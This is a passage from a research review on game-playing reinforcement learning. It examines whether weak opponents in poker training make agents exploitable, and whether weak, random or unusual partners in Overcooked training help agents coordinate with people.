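An agent can start exploiting an opponent before receiving a gift if it accepts a small expected loss. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors it accepts an expected loss of at most 0.01 points over the whole match. In the first round, it moves one percentage point of its play from scissors to paper. If the opponent plays rock, the agent's expected winnings are 0.02, so it can now risk 0.03. If the opponent keeps playing rock, this amount triples in each of the first few rounds, and by the sixth round the agent can play paper every time. If the opponent then switches to scissors, the agent may lose what it has gained,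 but its expected total never falls below −0.01. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) proves more generally that an agent in a repeated zero-sum game can exploit suboptimal strategies with essentially no expected risk.

An agent can profit from weak players without becoming much easier to exploit if it remembers how its opponent has played and limits its risk accordingly. Training a network against a mixture of weak and strong players may teach it to recognise weak ones, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that it limits its risk.

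### AlphaExploitem

AlphaExploitem, a poker agent by Murgoci and colleagues, learns to adapt in this way without an explicit limit. It adds a memory to AlphaHoldem's design. One part of the network summarises each completed hand against the current opponent, and another combines these summaries into a description of the session so far. Separate parts handle the cards and betting in the current hand.

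Besides a K-best league and older checkpoints, its training opponents in Leduc included eight hand-written weak players, such as one that raised 95% of the time and one that always called. Murgoci and colleagues then tested the agent against these eight and twelve new ones. They also tested it with its memory hidden, so that it treated every hand as the first. The table gives average winnings in big blinds per hand. The last row is the average that a perfect response to each weak player would earn, calculated from their figures:

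| | Weak players from training | New weak players |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| AlphaExploitem with memory hidden | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Equilibrium policy | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Perfect response to each | 1.53 | 1.92 |

The agent won about 72% of the possible amount from familiar weak players and 60% from new ones. Hiding its memory halved its winnings, so much of its success came from adapting during the session. These results are good evidence that training with weak players teaches an agent to exploit other weak players, at least when they have similar habits. In Kuhn poker, an even smaller game with three cards, the agent won 0.38 from familiar players and 0.10 from new ones. With its memory hidden, it won only 0.09 and 0.03.

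The evidence about safety is much weaker. Murgoci and colleagues tested the agent against an equilibrium policy in Leduc poker, and it nearly broke even. They take this to mean that its gains did not weaken its play. But an equilibrium policy doesn't change its play to punish an opponent, so an exploitable agent can still break even against it. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing rock breaks even against uniform random play, although its exploitability is 1.

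Two of the paper's own Kuhn poker players break exactly even with the equilibrium policy but lose 0.25 a hand to a best response. The "nit" bets or calls only when it holds the king, and the "maniac" always bets a jack if nobody has bet yet. AlphaExploitem could have weaknesses just as large and still do well in the equilibrium test.

The agent's results with hidden memory suggest how it plays before it knows its opponent. It won more than the equilibrium policy did from the weak players it had trained against, so its default play may already favour exploiting them. However, training against them may not be the cause, because an AlphaHoldem-style agent that trained without them won about 0.5 from the same group. Against the new weak players, the agent with hidden memory did no better than the equilibrium policy.

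An opponent can also manipulate an agent through its memory. A strong player could raise wildly for 20 hands until AlphaExploitem adapts, then exploit the adaptation. All the weak players in the Leduc tests followed fixed policies, so none of them used this strategy.

### Adapting within a safety limit

*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) deals with safety more directly. It introduces another Leduc agent with a memory, also called StratFormer. The agent trained against 50 weakened versions of an equilibrium policy, and played a tenth of its training sessions against the equilibrium policy itself. It learned to imitate a mixture of equilibrium play and the best response to its current opponent. The weight on equilibrium play was 35% against an equilibrium opponent and fell to zero against highly exploitable opponents.

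Against 12 new weak players, StratFormer won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than the equilibrium policy with the same cards. Most of this gain came from one extremely aggressive player, and without that player the average was about 0.04. Against a player who called slightly too often, StratFormer did 0.17 worse than the equilibrium policy, perhaps because it bluffed someone who rarely folded. Against the equilibrium policy itself, it did 0.05 worse than equilibrium play. Another version trained only towards best responses, with no separate first stage for learning to predict opponents. In a rougher test, it gained about as much from weak players but lost about twice as much against the equilibrium policy.

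Caen and colleagues didn't measure StratFormer's exploitability, but Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAdapt-Poker*, later did. They froze each agent's memory at several points chosen in advance and calculated how much a perfect opponent could win from the policy it would use in the next hand. Their own agent, SafeAdapt, starts from an equilibrium policy and has a fixed budget for departing from it during a session. Every departure uses up some of the budget, and the agent tries to save enough for better opportunities later. It returns to equilibrium play when the budget runs out or the opponent's behaviour suddenly changes. The table compares some of the agents, with gains and losses relative to the equilibrium policy:

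| Agent | Gain from weak opponents | Result against its worst opponent | Exploitability with memory frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium policy | 0 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Best response to estimated opponent | +0.110 | −0.185 | 0.156 |
| Restricted Nash response | +0.041 | −0.042 | 0.058 |
| StratFormer | +0.066 | −0.045 | 0.052 |
| SafeAdapt | +0.072 | −0.013 | 0.026 |

SafeAdapt got about two thirds of the simple best response's gain and was a sixth as exploitable. Removing the budget, which limits how much the agent adapts, raised the gain to 0.104 but increased the loss against its worst opponent to 0.092, so most of the safety came from that limit.

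Every adaptive agent was still more exploitable than the equilibrium policy. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that agents that don't try to exploit anyone may be exploitable too, so the fair comparison is with how exploitable an agent would have been without adapting. Even by that standard, adapting made the agents here more exploitable, though only slightly for SafeAdapt.

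Li and Huang's agent checks how exploitable a new strategy would be before using it. It starts with equilibrium play and records how often the opponent takes each action in different situations. It models the opponent as departing from equilibrium only where the statistical evidence is strong, and assumes the smallest departure that fits the evidence. It then computes a restricted response to this model and calculates exactly how exploitable that response is. It uses the response only if its exploitability is within a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. A mistaken model can therefore make the agent miss profits, but it can't raise its expected loss above the budget.

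In matches of 800 hands against 24 weak Leduc players, this agent's gain averaged 0.209 chips per hand by the end, and its exploitability never exceeded the budget. It also faced two opponents that knew its policy. One played a best response in every hand. It never won more than about 0.06 chips per hand on average from this agent, but it won 1.79 per hand from a version with no budget. The other pretended to be weak and then punished the agent for adapting. It won 0.009 per hand from the agent with a budget and 1.25 from the one without.

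Because of this caution, the agent missed most of the available profit. A perfect response to each opponent would have gained 1.169 on average, and the agent profited from only 13 of the 24. It had particular trouble confirming small mistakes spread over many situations. Twelve of the opponents made mistakes of this kind, and with a detector suited to longer matches, the agent exploited one of them after 800 hands and seven after 5,000. The limit on risk is looser than Ganzfried and Sandholm's, because the agent may risk 0.15 in every hand even if it has gained nothing from the opponent's mistakes.

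### A test that would settle the question

None of these experiments isolates the effect of weak opponents in training. Li and Huang varied the weight on a weak model but solved for each response directly instead of training an agent. Murgoci and colleagues trained agents with and without weak players, but they didn't vary the share or measure exploitability. Caen and colleagues trained with weak players throughout.

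A better experiment would train otherwise identical Leduc agents with weak players in 0%, 10%, 30% and 50% of their games, using several random seeds for each percentage. One set of agents would play the remaining games against copies of themselves, and another against exploiters that train only against the main agent. Based on the rock-paper-scissors calculation, weak players should do more harm to the agents that play copies of themselves.

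The researchers would then calculate each agent's exploitability exactly with its memory empty. They would repeat the calculation after sessions against an equilibrium policy, a maniac and a player who usually folds, as Hu and colleagues did with frozen memories. Leduc is small enough for exact calculation, and the results would distinguish how exploitable the agent is by default from how exploitable it is after adapting.

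A test with frozen memory can't measure how well opponents could exploit an agent by deliberately shaping its memory, so the experiment would also need to train a new adversary against each agent. The agent's network would stay frozen while its memory continued to update, and the adversary would be rewarded for its total winnings over the whole session. If the adversaries won no more from agents trained with weak players than from those trained without them, that would be good evidence that the weak players had done no harm. If they won more, comparing agents trained with different shares of weak players would show how large that share can be before the harm becomes serious.

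## Do low-skill partners in training help an agent work with people?

In a competitive game, training against weak opponents can teach an agent play that a stronger opponent would punish. This danger disappears when both players share a reward. The case for weak partners also looks stronger, because people vary in skill far more than copies of an agent do. An agent that has only worked with experts may not have learned what to do when its partner stands still or leaves a soup half made. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) ran the clearest direct test of this idea in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, which introduced Fictitious Co-Play.

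### How Fictitious Co-Play works

The method has two stages. In the first, the researchers train 32 agents separately by self-play. The agents differ only in their random seed, but that is enough to give them different habits. For example, two cooks can walk around a ring-shaped kitchen clockwise or anticlockwise, and separate runs may settle on different directions. The researchers then keep three frozen copies of each agent:

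- the untrained network, which still has its random starting values
- the copy whose score was closest to half of the final score
- the fully trained agent

This gives 96 partners at three levels of skill. The weaker ones require no extra training, because every self-play run passes through the lower levels.

In the second stage, one new agent trains with all 96 partners, one drawn at random for each game. The partners stay frozen so that the new agent has to do all the adapting. If they could learn too, the whole group could converge on one routine, and the agent would never need to handle any other. With frozen partners, one may always walk clockwise and the next counterclockwise. The agent isn't told which partner it has, but its network has a memory, so it can respond to what the partner has done so far.

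The name refers to fictitious self-play, but here the old versions of an agent stand in for less skilled people.

### Training without the weaker checkpoints

Strouse and colleagues tested the method in five Overcooked kitchens. They compared it with self-play, with a population of 32 agents that learned together, and with training on a behavioural clone of human players. Each agent then played with three kinds of new partner. The first was another clone, trained on separate recordings of people. The second was a group of 60 new self-play agents, of which a third were untrained, a third half-trained and a third fully trained. The third was five of the untrained agents from that group.

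Fictitious Co-Play scored highest with all three. It even beat the clone-trained agent when the partner was a clone. To find out how much the weaker checkpoints mattered, the researchers trained another agent with only the 32 fully trained partners. They also tried both versions with partners whose networks varied in size and in whether they had a memory. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game:

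| Training partners | With the human clone | With mixed self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three skill levels | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Fully trained only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Three skill levels, varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Fully trained only, varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Removing the weaker checkpoints cut the score with the human clone by more than half. The human-clone column is the most informative because none of these four agents had trained with a clone.

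The results in the last column are less impressive than they look because the untrained test partners, though new, came from the same procedure as a third of the training partners. The results mainly show that an agent copes with useless partners if it has practised with similar ones.

Strouse and colleagues meant the mixed group to test how agents play with varied but skilled partners, although a third of its members were untrained. If all the untrained partners gave about the same scores as the five tested separately, they account for roughly 60% of the gap in the middle column. The half-trained and fully trained partners would then average about 12.5 soups with the full method and 9.9 without the weaker checkpoints. So practice with weak partners seems to have helped with more capable ones too, but the published averages don't separate out the fully trained partners.

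### Skill, variety and the number of partners

Removing the weaker checkpoints also shrinks the pool from 96 partners to 32, so the agent might have done worse because it met fewer partners. Another experiment by Strouse and colleagues makes this unlikely. They varied the number of self-play runs and kept three checkpoints from each. With four runs, or 12 partners, the agent delivered 8.4 soups with the human clone, compared with 4.7 after training with 32 experts. The score rose to 10.6 with 32 runs and only to 10.8 with 128.

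The effect of skill is harder to separate from the effect of variety. When all the partners were fully trained, varying their networks raised the score with the human clone from 4.7 to 7.0. That recovers about two fifths of what the agent lost without the weaker checkpoints, so other kinds of variety can replace some of the checkpoints' benefit. But a small network without a memory may also play worse than a large one with a memory, so varying the networks may have brought back some differences in skill too. When the pool already contained weak checkpoints, varying the networks didn't help.

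*PopGen* (2026) gives separate evidence that variety matters. Its method aims for partners that behave differently but still play reasonably well. The training pool always held eight partners, some of them copies of one another, and increasing the number of distinct partners from three to four improved performance with new partners by 34%.

Strouse and colleagues used partners at three skill levels but didn't train a version with only one of the two weaker types, so the benefit may have come mostly from the untrained partners or mostly from the half-trained ones. An untrained agent does almost nothing useful, so its partner has to do nearly all the work, while a half-trained agent can cook but isn't reliable.

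Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2024), in *Diversity Is Not All You Need*, give a reason to doubt that partners with no style of their own are enough. They argue that training partners should be specialists, and they measure this in a version of Overcooked with several recipes. Diversity is the entropy (unpredictability) of the recipes that the whole population completes. Specialisation is high when each partner's own recipe is easy to predict. Adding the two gives

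diversity + specialisation = H(recipe) − average H(recipe for each partner)

where H is entropy. Suppose there are four recipes. If a quarter of the partners always make each one, the population's entropy is 2 bits and each partner's is zero, so the total is 2. If every partner picks a recipe at random, the population's entropy is still 2 bits, but each partner's is also 2, and the total is zero. Both populations are equally diverse, but only the first gives the agent a reason to work out what its partner wants.

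Charakorn and colleagues found that agents were less robust when trained with unspecialised partners or with overfit partners, which can work only with the agents they trained with. A common way to create varied partners is to reward them for doing badly with one another, but this tends to make them overfit. When the researchers trained new partners to reproduce the same specialities without overfitting, the resulting agents were more robust. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) raises a similar concern that partners who sabotage the team can make training harder.

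That paper also suggests that partners are useful when they call for different best responses. By this standard, one untrained partner may be worth including, because the agent's best response is to do the whole task alone, but a second adds little because it calls for the same response. Half-trained partners probably vary more, since they may have learned different parts of the task. Neither study varied skill directly, so they are better evidence about what makes a partner useful than about how weak it should be.

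### The study with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each person played 20 one-minute games across the five kitchens, with the partner changing from game to game, and earned ten cents for every dish served. After every two games, participants said which of the two partners they preferred.

Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with any of the three other types of agent. They also did much better than teams whose agent had trained without the weaker checkpoints, and that difference was statistically clearer than the one between Fictitious Co-Play and self-play. The comparison with and without weaker checkpoints is the best evidence that weak partners in training help an agent work with people, because it tests two versions of the same method with human partners.

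People also preferred Fictitious Co-Play to every alternative, though the preference over the clone-trained agent was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). In the two kitchens where the cooks were in separate rooms, people sometimes preferred other agents.

The recordings suggest why the agents did well. People spent much of their time standing still, which a self-play agent rarely sees its partner do. Fictitious Co-Play agents moved more than the other agents in four of the five kitchens, probably because stationary people blocked them less often. They also used both cooking pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant noticed that some partners walked around them, while others stayed stuck until the participant moved.

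The study is weaker evidence that human data are unnecessary. The two clones were built from only five recorded games per kitchen in total, and the clone-trained agent practised with one clone, while the Fictitious Co-Play agent practised with 96 partners. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining varied partners with human-like ones. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) supports this, noting that varied populations often take a lot of computation to train and still match real people poorly.

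### The cost of accommodating weak partners

An agent that expects a weak partner may stop relying on good ones. In a made-up example, passing ingredients across a counter produces 10 soups with a skilled partner but only 1 with a beginner, while working alone produces 6 with either. An agent that can't tell which partners are skilled should pass ingredients only if more than five ninths of them are. Otherwise, it should work alone, which produces 4 fewer soups than passing would in every game with a skilled partner. Only a third of the partners in Fictitious Co-Play are fully trained, so an agent that failed to recognise them could easily learn to work alone.

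Strouse and colleagues' results show that their agent can do much of the work itself. It delivered 8.6 soups per game with untrained partners, more than three quarters of its score with the mixed group. That average includes a kitchen where neither cook can make and serve a soup alone. An agent can therefore score highly either by helping its partner or by hardly needing one.

In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) counted how often one player's action made the other's next step possible, as when one puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. They excluded exchanges that didn't contribute to a finished soup and those in which the players just handed the same item back and forth. They paired leading cooperative agents with people and with models of people. The teams consistently had few such exchanges, and teams with higher scores did not necessarily cooperate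 more. When a partner tried to cooperate, the agents often failed to respond.

This is good evidence that scores overstate cooperation, but it doesn't show that weak training partners cause the problem. Self-play agents can also learn to work separately, because they seldom discover joint strategies during training. The problem may be fixable. In preliminary experiments, Biswas and colleagues rewarded agents for useful exchanges, and the agents cooperated more without losing points.

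Chess gives a more direct measure of the drawback. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024), each team pairs a strong program with a weak one, and a coin flip before every move decides which of them plays it. The weak teammate was a version of Maia that imitates players in roughly the bottom fifth on an online chess site. The researchers built three strong teammates for it and tested them against Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, which also had a Maia teammate.

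All three won more than half of the available points against Leela's team, and the best won 66.5%. That program won only 14% in ordinary chess against Leela, with no teammates. It succeeded as a teammate by choosing positions that Maia could handle. Its own moves lowered its team's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's moves. But its teammate's moves lowered that chance by only 3.37 points on average, compared with 4.21 for Leela's teammate. This second difference arose partly because the program also steered Leela's teammate into mistakes.

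That program calculated what its teammate was likely to do. Another was made by retraining Leela on games in which Leela and Maia shared a side. It also beat Leela's team, but it won only 12.5% of the points against the original Leela in ordinary chess. Practice with a weak partner evidently made it a better teammate but weakened its solo play, though some of that loss may have come from the small amount of retraining. A weaker program is not necessarily a better teammate. When Hamade and colleagues gave Maia the strong program's role, its team lost to Leela's.

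The chess programs were built only for games with a weak teammate. A training pool with both weak and skilled partners should reduce this limitation, provided the agent learns to tell them apart.

### Agents that estimate a partner's skill

A single agent trained with a varied pool doesn't always learn to adapt to each partner. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a guessing game. One player sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, and the other guesses the number or passes. Each signaller has its own code, which the guesser could learn over 16 rounds because both players see the answer after each one. But as the pool of signallers grew, an agent trained with all of them tended to settle on one cautious way of playing instead of learning each partner's code.

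Ni and colleagues instead group similar partners, train a specialist for each group and choose one by watching the current partner. This method did better than a single agent in the guessing game and in Overcooked, and its lead grew with the size of the pool. So adding weak partners may stop helping if the agent treats every partner the same.

*PECAN* (Lou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to skill, dividing training partners into low-, medium- and high-skill groups, again using untrained, half-trained and fully trained networks. In each round of training, PECAN creates a new partner by averaging the action probabilities of several agents from one group, with random weights. It most often chooses the group that is hardest for the agent to work with. A separate network learns to recognise a partner's group from earlier games, and the agent receives this estimate at the start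 of each new game.

In all five kitchens, PECAN outscored five other methods, including Fictitious Co-Play, when paired with a human clone. Removing the mixed partners lowered its average score by 18.1 points, and removing the skill estimate lowered it by 14.4. Each soup is worth 20 points. In one kitchen, the researchers gave the agent wrong skill estimates. A random estimate clearly lowered its score, and telling the agent that its partner was a copy of itself lowered the score much further. The agent had therefore learned to play differently with different partners.

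In a study with 15 people, PECAN again scored highest, and participants found it more adaptive than an agent from MEP, an earlier method that rewards varied partners. In one kitchen, the PECAN agent served an average of 12.25 dishes, compared with 6.75 for the MEP agent, largely because it collected soup from both pots. But MEP also trains with weak checkpoints, so the comparison shows the value of recognising weak partners and creating more varied ones, not of having weak partners at all. PECAN needs earlier games with the same person to make its estimate, so it has little information in the first game.

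Another approach is to estimate a partner's abilities without first training on a population. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) does this with an explicit model of those abilities, which the agent can reuse when the task changes. Agents from Fictitious Co-Play and PECAN learn one task at a time, so they can't apply what they learn about a person's skill to another task.

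### Studies with people in 2026

Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, trained agents with 16 partners that varied in both style and skill. Their method, IAD, gives an agent several distinct ways of playing and a second network that switches between them as the partner's behaviour changes. They compared it with Fictitious Co-Play's single agent and with two other methods that switch between ways of playing, HiPT and DIAYN. All four used the same training partners. These are average scores over the five kitchens, calculated from the published results:

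| Method | New artificial partners | Human clone | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAD | 107 | 90 | 95 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 80 | 69 | Not tested |
| HiPT | 75 | 59 | 64 |
| DIAYN | 12 | 15 | Not tested |

The scores varied greatly even though every agent trained with the same mixture of weak and skilled partners. A good training population is evidently not enough if the agent can't learn from it. When playing with people, IAD beat HiPT by 30% to 75%, depending on the kitchen, but only 24 people completed the study.

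Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent comparison with people in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. Their method, CECP, extends Fictitious Co-Play by varying the kitchen as well as the partner. They trained six self-play agents on thousands of computer-generated kitchens, kept early, middle and late checkpoints of each, and trained a new agent with these 18 partners. The new agent also learned to predict what would happen next in the game, which depends partly on what its partner does.

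In two standard kitchens, 73 people scored higher with CECP than with Fictitious Co-Play or any of four other methods. They also found CECP more adaptive and less frustrating, although it had never trained in those kitchens and Fictitious Co-Play and three of the other methods had. The agents trained on a single kitchen failed when they worked with artificial partners in 100 new kitchens. Training with weak partners may therefore do little to help an agent work with people in unfamiliar places.

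CECP's population was slightly less diverse than Fictitious Co-Play's and much less diverse than that of CoMeDi, another method in the study, as measured by how differently the partners act in the same situation. But CECP's agent learned to judge its partner's skill without labels. Zhang and colleagues could tell from the agent's internal state whether an artificial partner was an early, middle or late checkpoint, and the estimate improved during a game. When they applied the same test to games with people, the players classed as late checkpoints reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though the classes matched experience only loosely.

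The agent also acted on this information, for example when it held an onion and could put it in either of two pots. With a skilled partner, it usually chose the nearer pot, because the partner was likely to add another onion. With a weak partner, it tended to choose the pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking. Adjusting in this way avoids the drawbacks of treating every partner as a beginner.

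But the comparison with people doesn't isolate the effect of the weak checkpoints. The closest alternative trained on the same variety of kitchens but only with copies of itself, so it lacked both weak partners and skilled partners from other runs. It also lacked the prediction task, which improved CECP's scores with artificial partners. Ahmad and colleagues didn't train a version without weak partners either, so the 2021 comparison is still the most direct evidence from people. A stronger replication would keep the number of partners fixed, train separate agents with untrained, half-trained and only skilled partners, and report results separately for beginners and experienced players.

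## Can random or unusual behaviour stand in for human unpredictability?

Fictitious Co-Play varies its partners' skill, but people are also unpredictable in ways that have little to do with skill. A person may stop to think, change plans halfway across the kitchen or insist on carrying the plates. Recordings of people capture some of this but are expensive to collect, so researchers have looked for artificial substitutes. The simplest is a competent partner that sometimes acts at random.

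### Random actions in E3T

Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, introduced a method called E3T that needs no population. The agent trains with a copy of itself whose actions are partly random:

π_partner = (1 − ε) π_agent + ε π_random

π_random picks each of Overcooked's six actions with equal probability, and ε is the share of steps on which the partner uses π_random. With ε at 0.5, the partner acts at random on half its steps and follows the agent's own policy on the other half.

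E3T also has a network that predicts the partner's next action from the partner's last five moves, and the agent uses this prediction when choosing its own action. The partner gets a random prediction instead, to imitate people who ignore what the agent is doing.

Yan and colleagues tested E3T with a behavioural clone of human players in the five standard kitchens. The training times are for one kitchen:

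| Method | Average score with the clone | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 66 | 0.5 hours |
| Population-based training | 67 | 2.7 hours |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 72 | 7.6 hours |
| MEP | 90 | 17.9 hours |
| E3T | 114 | 1.9 hours |

Random actions don't explain all of this lead. In the kitchen where neither cook can make and serve a soup alone, E3T did best with no random actions (ε = 0), so its advantage over self-play there came from predicting the partner. In tests with other artificial partners, random actions alone improved on self-play in four of the five kitchens, and prediction alone did so in all five. Combining the two gave the best average.

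A three-player football task isolates the effect of random actions, because its agents had no prediction network. Teams trained by self-play scored in 79% of attempts when the players had trained together, but in only 7% when they came from separate runs. With random actions in training, the figures were 76% and 49%. Each method had only three runs, and the results behind the 49% figure varied widely between teams, but the gain is large. Random actions seem to stop teammates from depending on one exact routine.

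Yan and colleagues also had 20 people play 600 games with E3T and MEP agents. E3T scored higher on average, and people rated it more intelligent and more cooperative in every kitchen. The scores for the other methods came from earlier studies with different participants, so only the comparison with MEP is direct.

### How random actions differ from human mistakes

Random actions imitate people poorly because each is chosen independently of the one before, so a random partner doesn't hesitate for long or stick to a bad plan. Suppose the partner's policy is to keep walking. With ε at 0.5, it stands still on one step in twelve, and for five steps in a row only about once in 250,000 tries. People in Strouse and colleagues' study, however, spent much of their time standing still.

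In practice, a partner like this is mostly just slow. It makes perhaps half as much progress as a normal partner and sometimes gets in the way. Training with it probably teaches the agent to do more of the work and to avoid plans that need exact timing. Both habits help when working with people, which may be why E3T works even though its partners don't resemble people.

The best amount of noise also depends on the agent's partner. In the one kitchen where Yan and colleagues compared several noise levels, 0.5 worked best with the human clone and 0.3 with other trained agents. They suggest this is because the clone often does nothing, so the agent needs to coordinate with it less. They also prove a limit on how much noise can harm the agent's play with a competent partner, but the limit is too loose to help choose a noise level. If future rewards are discounted by 1% per step, a common setting,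 it rules out a total loss only when fewer than 0.25% of actions are random.

E3T has performed fairly well in later comparisons. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), it beat every other method tested except the paper's own, which learns to recognise a partner's strategy.

### Varying the kitchen instead of the partner

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) took almost the opposite approach. They trained an agent only with a copy of itself, but in a different kitchen each time. A program takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, moves the pots, onions, plates and serving counters, and sometimes rotates the result. It can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens in which the cooks can make soup. The researchers kept the original five out of training.

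Training in new kitchens can prepare an agent for new partners. A habit such as always walking clockwise is useful only in some kitchens, so an agent that trains in thousands of them has to learn rules that work more widely, such as getting out of its partner's way. Jha and colleagues call these rules general norms of cooperation.

They first tested the idea in a small grid game in which two agents get a reward for standing on different green squares. Self-play agents settled on who goes where and often failed with partners from other runs. Fictitious Co-Play agents learned to take whichever square was free, but failed when the squares moved. Agents trained with randomly placed squares reached 93% of the maximum reward with new partners in an arrangement they had never seen, compared with 95.5% for perfect play.

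In Overcooked, cross-environment cooperation (CEC) did better than Fictitious Co-Play and E3T when paired with agents from separate runs, although those two methods had trained in the test kitchens. Fictitious Co-Play and E3T both scored zero in 100 new kitchens.

The results with people were more mixed. Jha and colleagues recruited 80 people to play in the two hardest standard kitchens. CEC scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T, which had practised with random partners and had the advantage of having trained in those kitchens. People nevertheless rated CEC as more adaptive and less frustrating than E3T, and CEC collided with them least often. It often gave way to the person even when this lowered the score, and it adapted to people who were playing badly.

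### Adding random partners to varied kitchens

Since CEC and E3T each worked separately, Jha and colleagues combined them by training CEC agents with E3T's partners, which took half their actions at random. In the five standard kitchens, the average score with agents from separate runs fell from 130.51 to 28.21, the lowest of any method they tested.

In the 100 new kitchens, the combination scored 58.13, compared with 41.73 for a version of CEC with extra training in a single kitchen. That extra training had already made CEC worse in new kitchens, so the difference is less encouraging than it looks.

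Jha and colleagues think the random partners made training too noisy. Both the kitchen and the partner's behaviour kept changing, so the agent probably needed a larger network and more training. After the same amount of training, its reward was about half that of ordinary CEC. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since a partner that acts randomly half the time gets less done, but this doesn't explain the agent's low scores with normal partners afterwards.

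The fixed amount of noise may also be part of the explanation. About a fifth of the generated kitchens had the same walls as the kitchen where Yan and colleagues found that random actions didn't help. When each cook depends on the other to make a soup, a partner that acts at random half the time may give the agent little reward to learn from.

### Combining both kinds of variety

The CECP study by Zhang and colleagues started from this failure. The first of its two main changes was to replace random partners with frozen ones that had trained across many kitchens. Each of these partners has consistent habits, such as which way it walks round the ring-shaped kitchen, and the habits differ between partners. An agent can learn to recognise such a habit during a game, whereas a random partner's last action doesn't help it predict the next one.

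The second change was to make the agent predict what happens next. One part of its network summarises the game so far. Another part uses this summary and the agent's own action to predict the next state of the kitchen. Training maximises

J − λL

where J is the expected score, L is the prediction error and λ sets how much the error matters. The prediction task encourages the agent to learn about its partner, and it gives the network something to learn on every step, even in games with few soups.

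The prediction task helped, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test it with random partners, so it isn't clear how much the more consistent partners contributed. The method also used much more computation than CEC. The six partners and the final agent each trained for 3 billion steps.

A small foraging game shows why varied partners are still useful when the environment varies. Two agents get a reward only if they both go to the same goal, out of two. CEC agents did well when the goals moved, but their scores fell when they played with partners from other runs. When both the goals and the partners were new, they scored about half as much as CECP. Varying the environment had evidently not stopped self-play agents from settling on habits that partners from other runs didn't share.

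CECP's agents also predicted people's movements better than chance, and did so best in games that went well. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that skilled people are easier to predict. But the agents' internal summary captured a partner's general level of skill better than its specific intentions, so the agents may still be unprepared for a skilled person with an unusual plan. The tests with people didn't include E3T, so they don't show whether CECP would beat it in kitchens where both had trained.

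An earlier study had some success varying both the kitchen and the partner. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent with frozen copies of its past selves in 6,000 generated kitchens, mostly choosing the pairs of kitchen and partner in which the agent scored lowest. When the partner was a model of a human player, this agent outscored agents trained with three other ways of choosing in all five test kitchens. Previous methods for competitive games had looked for situations in which the agent did much worse than an ideal player could. The study found that using low scores worked better for cooperation, though a low score can also mean that a kitchen is slow to work in.

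### Partners that avoid part of the game

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, produce unusual partners by closing off part of the game. They pick a state, such as one where a cook stands in a particular passage, and penalise the partner for getting close to it. The partner still wants to deliver soup, so it has to find another way. Its reward becomes

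r′ = r − α Σ 1 / (distance to blocked state + a small constant)

where r is the normal reward, α sets the size of the penalty, and the sum runs over the blocked states. In most kitchens, one blocked state at a time worked best.

Two networks train side by side. The first receives information about which states are blocked and learns to work around them by playing with a copy of itself. The second is the agent that will eventually play with people. It plays half of its games with a copy of itself and half with the first network, and it gets the normal reward without information about which states are blocked. For this agent, the first network is an off-meta partner rather than an erratic one, because its odd habit, such as never using the shorter route, is consistent.

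Blocking the wrong state can make a partner useless. A partner that can't go near the plates, for example, can't serve. The method therefore estimates how much blocking each state lowers the partner's score (the loss) and chooses states with probability proportional to exp(−β × loss). β starts at zero, which makes all states equally likely, and ends at 1, where a state that lowers the score by 4 points is chosen about 5% as often as one that lowers it by 1 point. Sampling all states equally throughout reduced the average score from 279 to 239, so some kinds of bad play were evidently less useful than others.

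The clearest results come from a game in which four agents must each reach a different goal. They can divide the goals in 24 ways, so agents from separate runs rarely agree. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with their own copies and 77 with agents from separate runs. E3T scored 990 and 131, while state blocking scored 982 and 957. Random actions didn't teach E3T's agents to handle other ways of dividing the goals, probably because the partner still preferred the same goal between its random moves.

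State blocking also did best in Overcooked. These are averages over the five standard kitchens, calculated from the published scores:

| Method | With its own copy | With agents from separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| State blocking | 306 | 279 |
| Self-play | 280 | 154 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 222 | 224 |
| CEC | 180 | 156 |
| E3T | 188 | 126 |

State blocking also uses E3T's random actions and prediction network, so without the blocked partners it is essentially E3T. Removing those partners lowered its average to 126, the same as E3T's. This is good evidence that consistent detours provide a benefit that random actions don't.

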